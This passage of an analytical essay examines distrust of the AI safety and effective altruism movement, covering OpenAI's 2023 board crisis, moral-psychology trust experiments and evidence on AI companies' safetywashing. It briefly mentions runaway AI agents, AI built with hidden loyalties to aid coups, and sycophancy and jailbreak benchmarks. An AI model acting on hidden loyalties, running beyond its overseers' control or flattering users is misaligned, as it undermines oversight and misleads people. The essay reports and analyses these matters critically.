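Some people who feared AI decided to build it themselves. Altman testified that he and his co-founders started OpenAI in 2015 partly because they thought no one person, "no matter how good their intents are", should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all subjects. They also wanted a counterweight to Google. The journalist Rocket Drew reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 over a disagreement about how to run such a company given the risks. They founded Anthropic with other former colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 to start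 Safe Superintelligence. In each case the founders doubted that an existing company could be trusted with the technology, and outsiders then had to trust the founders' new company as well.

*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial reprinted in the Hindustan Times, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic both grew out of the belief that people who understand the dangers of AI should control its development. It argues that the founders have probably sped up AI's progress by adding competitors. It also claims that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI, but it cites nobody who says so. The editorial is also imprecise about OpenAI, whose best-known founders, Altman and Musk, did not come from effective altruism. Anthropic has much closer ties to the movement.

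Founding an AI company is weak evidence of the founder's motives, because someone who sincerely fears AI and someone who wants wealth and power might both do it. Keeping a promise that puts the company at a disadvantage to its competitors would be better evidence, but the companies have since weakened or dropped some of their safety pledges.

Even if every founder were benign, the people who end up in charge might not be. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that whoever controls AGI will most likely be very good at wielding power, and that it would be very hard for a saint to gain that position. He compared the choice to choosing between politicians.

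### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI had tried to constrain itself. A charity controlled the business, and most directors were independent and held no shares. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been cautiously optimistic about an organisation "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra.

On 17 November 2023 the board used its power to dismiss Altman. The directors wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that they had lost confidence in him, but they gave no example (OpenAI, 2023). Mira Murati, whom they made interim chief executive, pressed them for a fuller justification. Within days nearly all the staff had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and on 21 November OpenAI agreed to take him back.

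Many people saw the firing as effective altruists seizing control. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) counted three of the six directors as having deep ties to the movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at a think tank it funded, and McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions. The third, Adam D'Angelo, had a much weaker connection, having worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of his software company. Two months earlier, OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists, so it now seemed to have hidden the ties.

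Investors had a lot of money at stake. In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Only the week before, he had told a conference that people worried too much about the company's structure. McCauley later testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

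The directors then made the theory more believable by asking Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to replace Altman and perhaps merge the two companies, as Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) reported. Anyone who already suspected a plot could now point to a board with effective altruist members offering OpenAI to the AI company closest to effective altruism.

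Later evidence mostly contradicts the idea of a plot to stop AI. That December, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the decision to remove Altman was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, and denied wanting to slow the company down (Fortune, 2023). The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the decision, interviewing dozens of people and reading more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released, WilmerHale attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but in haste, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI's new leadership commissioned the review and published only the summary, but the finding about motive agrees with what its ousted critics say.

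Musk's lawsuit produced more detail. Toner said in video testimony that the directors had seen "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). She also testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In his deposition he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He took much of the memo's evidence from Murati and did not check it with the others involved.

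Murati's testimony is especially useful because she had wanted Altman to stay, yet she described him as deceptive at times (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman told the court that he is honest and trustworthy. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the suit was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors.

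Safety played some part in the quarrel. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman started lying to other directors to push her out after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever said that during the crisis executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied that this would be consistent with the company's mission. Her reply would alarm an investor whatever her reasons for firing Altman were.

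The OpenAI board's approach to Anthropic is also harder to dismiss. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more supportive of a merger than he was, though Toner publicly disputed his account of the talks. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* quotes Toner's own testimony, in which she called making Amodei chief executive "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

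Amodei's refusal may not have been a sacrifice that only a benign group would make. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic was excited by the idea and that the talks ended over practical obstacles. If those obstacles would have stopped any company, a power-hungry one would have declined too, and the refusal is weak evidence of motive.

The episode hurt the movement in two ways. It made people with ties to the movement look eager for power because they had used a power they legally held. Their decision was also reversed, which suggested that the arrangements meant to restrain AI companies could not withstand pressure from staff and investors with billions at stake. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* blamed the board's collapse on the force of money. Jaan Tallinn, one of the movement's largest donors, told Semafor that "the world should not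 rely on such governance working as intended".

### Have any remedies worked?

Companies have tried sharing control internally for longer than any other remedy, with poor results. After the crisis, OpenAI enlarged its board, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened a whistleblower hotline. But Rosie Campbell, who had been on an OpenAI team that worried about a few companies gaining disproportionate control of AI, testified that the new directors had less experience with safety. In late 2024 OpenAI told her it was dissolving the team. Anthropic has a trust whose members own no shares and can appoint a majority of its directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change that arrangement without the trustees' consent, so the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board might defeat the trust too.

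Outside evaluators can show what a model can do and whether a company follows its own rules, but not what its leaders will want in five years. Evaluators with ties to the movement also do little to reassure people who distrust it. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's runaway agents, the Stanford Review treated their funding and personal connections as signs of a conspiracy. Evaluators employed by a government or chosen jointly by several rival parties would be harder to dismiss this way.

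Treaties have sometimes solved the commitment problem between states, at least for a while. Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's compliance, so neither had to rely on the other's promises. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating the agreement. An AI treaty would need similar inspections, and countries have not agreed on any. It would also do more to reassure the US government about China than to ease Sankar's concerns about effective altruists.

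Some people in and around the movement now study how to stop anyone from using AI to take power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025 through Forethought, a research organisation that William MacAskill helped found. They argue that a coup has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could replace them with systems that never refuse an order. A leader might also build secret loyalties into AI systems that others rely on, or restrict the most capable systems to a small circle. The report recommends audits for hidden loyalties, systems that refuse to help with coups, and access for several institutions instead of one. It names the heads of AI companies, as well as heads of state, as possible plotters.

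Publishing a report takes little sacrifice, so on its own it is weak evidence that the movement will not take power. The report's recommendations would constrain the companies and governments that adopted them, including the movement's friends at Anthropic. So far there is no sign that this research has changed a hostile critic's mind, and it is probably too new and too little known to have done so.

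### Who gains power from regulation?

Safety advocates often answer the charge of power-seeking by saying that they ask legislatures for laws. A law gives power to officials who answer to voters, and a later legislature can repeal it, so a movement that wanted to rule would be unlikely to choose this approach.

The critics reply that officials depend on experts, and that many of the experts on AI risk come from the movement. Richard Ngo noted that most regulatory proposals would have safety experts decide which models companies may release, and Horizon's fellows already help write the laws. In the critics' view, the movement can therefore gain power by staffing the government, without holding office. Libertarians add that a government able to monitor every large cluster of chips is dangerous no matter who advises it. The research on AI-enabled coups gives them some support, since it includes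 heads of state among the people who might attempt one.

Whether the critics are right depends largely on how much a law leaves to officials' judgment. A rule requiring companies to publish their safety test results gives officials little to decide. A licensing agency can keep a product off the market, so who works there and where they worked before matter a great deal.

New federal rules in the autumn of 2026 would have given power to the Trump administration, whose officials were calling the movement dystopian and dangerous. A group that wanted to control AI would rarely ask its enemies to regulate it, so by the reasoning of the agency example, the movement's requests for regulation should also make an observer somewhat less suspicious. A critic could still answer that administrations change and that the advocates expect to have friends in the next one. The advocates could respond by backing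 a bill that reserves seats on the regulator for their opponents and bars anyone whose salary the movement's donors have recently paid.

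## Are people who judge only by results trusted less?

Richard Ngo thought the movement seeks power partly because many of its members lean towards consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged only by their results. Critics fear that consequentialists will lie, steal or hurt others whenever the results look good enough. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation with the psychologist Molly Crockett, Daniel Kahneman explained that people would trust consequentialists less because a consequentialist might decide to break a rule in their dealings with you, and you cannot know in advance when. Crockett and her colleagues ran experiments to test whether people do trust consequentialists less.

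### Pushing a man off a footbridge

*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) used a well-known puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. American participants, recruited online, read two other people's answers. One person would push the man because it is better to save five lives than one, and the other would refuse because killing is wrong even if it has good consequences.

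In the first experiment, 195 participants rated the person who refused as far more moral (d = 1.10) and more trustworthy (d = 1.07). The d value is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

Participants had nothing at stake when they gave ratings, so another 144 played a game for real money. Each could send part of a small sum to a partner. The experimenters multiplied whatever the player sent, and the partner chose how much to give back. Players sent 59% of their money to partners who would refuse to push the man and 40% to partners who would push him (d = 0.46). People did act on their distrust, though the effect was smaller than in the ratings.

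Whether people distrusted someone who would sacrifice one life to save five depended on the version of the puzzle. In the switch version, Adam can save the five workers by switching the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In an experiment with 740 participants, those who read the footbridge version trusted the person who would sacrifice one life much less than the person who would not (d = 0.89), but those who read the switch version trusted the two almost equally (d = 0.05). Given a choice of partner, 64% of those who read the switch version preferred somebody who would pull the switch.

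In another puzzle, a trapped soldier begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death. Players sent more money to a partner who would kill the soldier (64%) than to one who would not (51%), even though they rated the second partner as more moral. Everett and colleagues concluded that people are wary of anyone willing to use another person as a mere tool. Counting lives does not seem to bother them much if nobody is used this way or if the person who dies has asked to die.

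### Helping strangers instead of family

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018) separates two parts of consequentialist thinking. "Instrumental harm" is the willingness to hurt some people for the greater good, and "impartial beneficence" is equal concern for everyone's welfare. A person can hold one of these attitudes without the other. Effective altruists are better known for giving money to distant strangers, which reflects impartial beneficence, than for being willing to hurt people for the greater good.

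Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, compared reactions to instrumental harm and impartial beneficence in four experiments with 2,086 participants. In one story about impartial beneficence, a grandmother could either pay for her grandson's car repairs or give the money to charity. In the first experiment the charity was the Against Malaria Foundation, a favourite of effective altruists. About four-fifths of participants thought she should help her grandson. They also rated people who had chosen each option as a potential friend, spouse, boss or president.

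The table gives the range of d across the experiments. A positive d means participants preferred the person who refused to do harm or who put family first, and a negative d means they preferred the consequentialist.

| Role | Harming one person to save many (three experiments) | Helping strangers instead of family (four experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0.77 to 1.35 | 0.39 to 0.87 |
| Spouse | 0.60 to 1.35 | 0.54 to 0.97 |
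| Boss | 0.19 to 0.91 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| Political leader | −0.13 to 0.49 | −0.42 to 0.00 |

People who were willing to do harm were trusted less in almost every role, though the results for political leaders varied. Participants found people who cared as much about strangers as about those close to them less attractive as friends or spouses, but never clearly thought them worse leaders, and in two of the four experiments thought them better ones.

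In every experiment, participants rated people who favoured strangers as far less loyal than people who put family first (d = 1.15 to 1.61), but didn't see them as bad or insincere. They rated the two groups about equally moral in three experiments. In the fourth, they rated those who favoured strangers only slightly less moral and credited them with more altruistic motives (d = 0.76).

Everett and colleagues warned that effective altruists might face "stumbling blocks" because their principles recommend the choices that participants disliked in a friend. They also suspected that people want leaders to be impartial only within limits. A president should not favour his relatives, but voters would probably not admire one who neglected his country to help a poorer one.

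### Leaders in the pandemic

*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021) tested something close to that suspicion in a much larger sample of 23,929 people, recruited in 22 countries in late 2020. Participants read about leaders who had taken a side in one of five disputes about COVID-19.

Three of the disputes involved harming some people for the benefit of others: whether hospitals should give scarce ventilators to younger patients first, whether a government should consider reopening schools and the economy or stay in lockdown, and whether everyone should have to carry a device that tracks their movements. The other two were about whether a country should keep protective equipment and new medicines for its own citizens or send them wherever people needed them most.

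Participants said how much they trusted each leader. Many also voted for someone to control a group's donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. On both measures, leaders lost trust if they accepted harm to some people for the sake of others, and gained trust if they wanted to share supplies with the rest of the world.

So people were not put off by leaders who gave foreigners equal weight, at least in a pandemic. The setting probably helped, because sending medicine abroad can also protect people at home from infection. A vote about a donation to an international charity may also favour candidates who care about foreigners.

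### Do people simply trust those who agree with them?

The 2016 result held up in a close replication by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. Theirs is the only attempt listed in the FORRT replication database entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, which counts it as successful. But Bostyn later found a serious complication.

Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, had a journal approve their plan before they collected data. They wrote a story about a gas leak in a military hospital, where a doctor can save several patients by letting the gas reach one soldier. Each participant played eight trust games with partners who had given different answers to this dilemma. Participants also said what they would do themselves.

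Participants mostly trusted whoever agreed with them. On a five-point scale, those willing to sacrifice the soldier rated partners who would do the same about 1.2 points higher than partners who would refuse. Participants who would refuse rated willing partners about 0.8 points lower than partners who would also refuse. Most participants favoured the sacrifice in this story, so on average they trusted consequentialists more. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the soldier's suffering was a means of saving the patients or only a side effect, though results from the footbridge and switch puzzles had suggested it would.

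Results from one story aren't enough to overturn the earlier work. The researchers also excluded 470 of their 1,400 participants, mostly because of a comprehension question they later thought was confusing, but including them barely changed the results. The same preference for like-minded people appears in the 2018 experiments on sacrifice. In the first footbridge experiments, however, participants who would push the man themselves showed no preference for a partner who agreed with them, so agreement doesn't explain all the results.

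People who would sacrifice one person to save others may not deserve the distrust they receive. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are* reports a paid trust game in which participants expected partners who rejected the sacrifice to be more trustworthy, but those partners were no more trustworthy than the others. These games involve small sums, and they show little about how someone would behave if they thought human survival was at stake.

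### Resentment of do-gooders

People can also dislike someone for being too good. In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked meat eaters about vegetarians. In the first study, 47% of participants used at least one negative word to describe vegetarians, and their words tended to be more negative the more they expected vegetarians to feel morally superior. In the second study, participants who imagined how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians gave lower ratings than participants who rated them first.

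This could easily apply to effective altruists, who give away a tenth of their income and often avoid meat. Some of them also tell other people that they are donating to the wrong causes. The New Republic describes a talk in which Peter Singer argued against donating money to provide a blind American with a guide dog, because the same money could do far more against blindness in poor countries. Anyone who has given to a guide dog charity may hear this as a reproach.

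Minson and Monin's theory is a less convincing explanation for hostility to AI safety. Most people have never had to decide whether to build an advanced AI, so they have no reason to feel accused by a warning about it. The theory fits people who build or finance such systems better, and Jacob Coxon's resignation post was a very public reproach to them. It predicts that they will look for faults in whoever reproaches them, but nobody seems to have tested this on investors.

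### Does effective altruism permit harmful means?

The Dossier, a newsletter, argues that if only consequences matter, an effective altruist may lie whenever a lie does more good. Its main recent example is Liron Shapira, who hosts a YouTube channel about the danger from AI and registered as a Republican to make the issue bipartisan. The Dossier calls this a noble lie, but Shapira announced his reason publicly, so it is unclear whom he deceived.

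The Economist's editorial, reprinted in the Hindustan Times, praises the movement's charity and its record of predicting progress in AI, but objects that its calculations give too little weight to duties such as keeping promises and looking after one's family. It warns that people who believe they are acting for trillions of future humans could end up justifying atrocities, though it adds that effective altruists are not about to commit any.

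In practice the movement asks for much less than the theory might require. Its best-known commitment, the giving pledge, is a promise, and it leaves up to 90% of income for the giver and their family. The movement's leading writers also rejected harmful means before the fraud at FTX came to light. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill wrote that calculations which seem to justify harm are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome. Toby Ord warned in *The Precipice* (2020) that people with a very important cause are tempted to do whatever it takes, and must resist. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay that people should distrust their own noble reasons for seizing power, because humans are so good at finding such reasons.

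The Dossier quotes Singer's defence that wise utilitarians "know that honesty is the best policy". This is weaker than a side constraint because it makes honesty depend on results. Suppose an advocate thinks that lying to Congress would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million, which would save 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive on average. If the lie has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would raise the risk by 20 in a million, the expected damage is two in a million and the advocate should tell the truth. If the chance of exposure is only 2%, the expected damage falls to 0.4 in a million, and by the same reasoning the advocate should lie.

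Sam Bankman-Fried seems to have rejected even Singer's defence. Caroline Ellison testified at his trial that he did not think utilitarian arguments for rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" worked. His case shows that someone close to the movement could ignore its warnings, but not that the warnings were insincere. Still, outsiders cannot tell which members treat honesty as binding and which would reconsider it if the stakes were high enough.

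### The attacks of 2026

The White House memo's complaint that effective altruists put "shrimp over families" is about impartial concern. The experiments suggest that this complaint should make them sound like disloyal friends but do little damage to their standing as leaders. The memo's line about "foreigners over citizens" may even be a poor way to win over the public, since leaders who shared medicine abroad in the pandemic study gained trust. However, none of these experiments tested concern for shrimp, which people may tolerate much less than concern for foreign patients. Doubts about loyalty could also matter more to a president than to voters, because a president wants advisers who will put him first.

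Shyam Sankar's charge that a new vanguard wants to restrict everyone else is closer to instrumental harm. Leaders who accepted that kind of trade-off in the pandemic, including those who wanted compulsory tracking devices, lost trust. If AI safety advocates call for monitoring every large cluster of chips, some people may trust them less too.

But the movement's opponents also justify risks by their results. Marc Andreessen claims in his 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and he compares preventing a life-saving AI to murder. Someone who accepts a small chance of catastrophe in return for new medicines is making much the same trade-off as a leader who would reopen an economy and accept more deaths. So an objection to consequentialism is unlikely to be why investors such as Andreessen attack the movement. The 2023 gas leak experiment suggests a simpler reason, which is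 that they distrust people who have reached the opposite conclusion.

In all of these experiments, people judged a stranger or a leader from very little information, often a single answer to a dilemma. None tested reactions to a movement with donors, staff in Congress and laws it wants passed, and the participants had no investments in AI companies at stake. The results are a better guide to how the accusations might affect ordinary listeners than to why Sankar or the memo's author made them. Even among ordinary listeners, the effect may be small, since very few *Pulse* respondents disliked the description of effective altruists as people who compare charities by their results.

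## Has safetywashing by AI companies discredited safety warnings?

A reputation for safety helps AI companies win business customers, hire researchers who worry about the technology and persuade governments to leave them alone. This gives the companies a reason for safetywashing, or passing off ordinary work as a contribution to safety. One of Richard Ngo's readers thought safetywashing had hurt the AI safety movement. On this account, people notice the exaggeration and learn to discount talk about safety, even from independent researchers and charities, because they use the same words as the companies. There is plenty of evidence about the companies' conduct, but very little about whether the distrust spreads beyond them.

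### A word borrowed from environmentalism

Scholl's short LessWrong post *Safetywashing* (2022) modelled the term on greenwashing, the practice of making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. His example was the oil company Chevron, which, by his account, spent little maintaining its two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions advertising it. But he did not think greenwashing always required a lie. He thought hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably do some good and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care, though hotels might care less if water and power were cheaper.

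Scholl saw something similar in a start-up that was training AI to operate every kind of software, which it called the "safest path to general intelligence". He admitted he knew its plans only from its website. He was writing for people who work on alignment, and expected more people to pretend to belong to their field as it attracted more money and attention. Another writer had drafted nearly the same argument for the Effective Altruism Forum before noticing Scholl's. So "safetywashing" began as a warning within the movement, whose organisations have since published much of the evidence against the companies.

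### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

Companies often support their claims with benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), titled after Scholl's word, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's 12 results into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of scores varies most. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

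For *n* models, with *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks, the measure they used (Spearman's correlation) is

1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

If five models rank the same on both tests, except that the third and fourth swap places, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. A company can raise its score on a safety test with a correlation this high just by training a more capable model. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

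| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, sex or race | 33.2% |
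| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants to hear | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that would help to make biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A negative figure means that more capable models did worse, so the dangers in the last two rows grow as AI advances. The researchers also criticized work of their own, since Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center and had the idea for the paper, had helped to create ETHICS.

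These results show that safetywashing would be easy, but not that companies do it on purpose. Ren and colleagues give one real case, in which Google DeepMind reported its results on part of a bias benchmark as a sign of safety. The benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison, and it correlated with capability at 76.8%. Ren and colleagues also blame researchers, who have a reason to describe ordinary work as safety research in grant applications. Much of that grant money comes from the movement's own donors.

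A more truthful model is better for its users whatever caused the improvement. The objection is that the company takes credit for extra safety work it hasn't done.

In a later preprint, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, independent researchers Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four tests of AI agents on up to 22 models. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and picks out the unsafe ones. How closely the results tracked general knowledge depended on how they were scored. Accuracy across safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16.

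R-Judge's official score, F1, also rewards a model that answers "unsafe" every time. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, such a model catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives it 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower. The tests also ranked the models' safety differently. A small Llama model came first of 18 at avoiding harmful tasks, but it correctly labeled only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as safe. A company could therefore report whichever score makes its model look safer without saying anything false.

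Even a good score on a safety benchmark may be weak evidence about harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only for dangers people already know about, 79% rely mainly on the share of tests a model passes, and only 36 distinguish between mild and severe harm.

### Promises to governments

Outsiders can check companies' promises more easily than they can check benchmarks. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, and Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions about the commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30, Anthropic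 24 and Apple four.

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment to protect their model weights, which a thief could copy and run without any safeguards. The average score for this commitment is 17% in the paper's summary but 22.9% in its results section. The companies' individual scores fit the lower figure.

The researchers counted only what companies had published themselves, and most of the commitments did not oblige them to publish anything, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. A company might guard its weights well without publishing how. Some high scores also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

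In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each company had to say which risks it would consider intolerable and publish a framework for avoiding them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the companies' promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not avoid those risks.

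The frameworks were due by February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog charity, found that ten of the original 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled all of the promise. It gave six of them an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, shows 12 companies with a published framework and eight without one, though IBM and Samsung had published documents of other kinds. One of the eight, the Chinese company Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

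Publishing a framework is also much easier than committing to follow it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best part of every rival's framework would have scored 54%. The criteria may be harsh on a young industry, and the scores measure documents rather than behaviour. But most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so they could decide against those steps without breaking a commitment.

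### Computing power for alignment, and the pledge to pause

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. Ten months later, Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that the team had never received that share, citing unnamed people familiar with its work. According to Quartz's summary of the report, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

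Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team. The anonymous former insiders may have had grievances, and the four years had not run out, but once OpenAI had closed the team, it was very unlikely to give it the promised fifth of its compute.

Anthropic changed its policy more publicly. In 2023 it promised to pause development of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

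Anthropic did this openly, so the charge of deception is weaker than in OpenAI's case. The reasoning is also easy to follow, since a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But the pledge was supposed to hold under competitive pressure. Researchers who had joined Anthropic because of it, and advocates who had cited it as a model for the industry, learned that Anthropic would keep it only until doing so put the company at a disadvantage.

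In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Its seven outside reviewers gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out, several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about AI risk, so other reviewers might have given higher grades. The finding about the pledges doesn't depend on the grades, because anyone can compare the companies' old policies with the new ones.

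### Are the warnings marketing, or a bid for favourable rules?

Few people read audits of safety frameworks. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but no published poll seems to show that this is because of broken safety promises rather than fear of losing their own jobs or general dislike of the industry. The accusation that companies exaggerate the danger from AI for profit has reached a much wider audience than the audits have.

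Some critics say AI companies' safety warnings are marketing, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Others say the warnings serve regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own benefit. David Sacks made this second charge in October 2025, after Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

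The strategy Sacks described can work. If a safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. The larger company might gladly pay that to get rid of a smaller competitor.

But the law that Anthropic had just supported was badly suited to this purpose. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. Dario Amodei replied to Sacks that the law's requirements do not apply to companies with revenue below $500 million, which exempts nearly all start-ups. Licensing would fit the theory better, and Sam Altman had asked Congress for it in 2023, but Clark had opposed it. Sacks also had a stake in the dispute, since his firm invests in AI start-ups.

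SB 53 punishes companies for breaking commitments they write themselves, so a company can reduce its legal risk by committing to less. Neither man seems to have mentioned this side effect. It may be part of why companies softened their pledges in 2026, though nobody has shown that it is.

Regulatory capture and safetywashing also require nearly opposite behavior. To capture a regulator, a company would alarm people enough to demand rules that it can help write, whereas to avoid regulation it would assure them that it has the danger under control. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match the companies' positions on legislation. This looks much more like safetywashing than a campaign for regulation. A company could still oppose one bill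 and later welcome another that suited it, so the evidence counts against a general strategy of capture but doesn't rule out individual attempts.

Companies can use some safety statements as marketing because the statements commit them to very little. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all these offers depended on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause. An executive can therefore look responsible by making such an offer while expecting never to have to act on it.

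Calling a product dangerous is a risky way to sell it, however. Anthropic had described how its Mythos system could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. In June 2026, the company released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the system on national security grounds.

Palisade Research, a charity that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published interviews with current and former employees of AI companies about existential risk. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in his newsletter, thezvi, that such interviews tend to feature former employees because the companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current ones from speaking about the subject. He argues that a company that wanted to spread fear as advertising would encourage its staff to talk. Mowshowitz shares the movement's fears, and such a company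 might also want to control who delivers the message. Still, it is hard to see what Anthropic gained from Jacob Coxon's resignation post.

### What it cost to give the warnings

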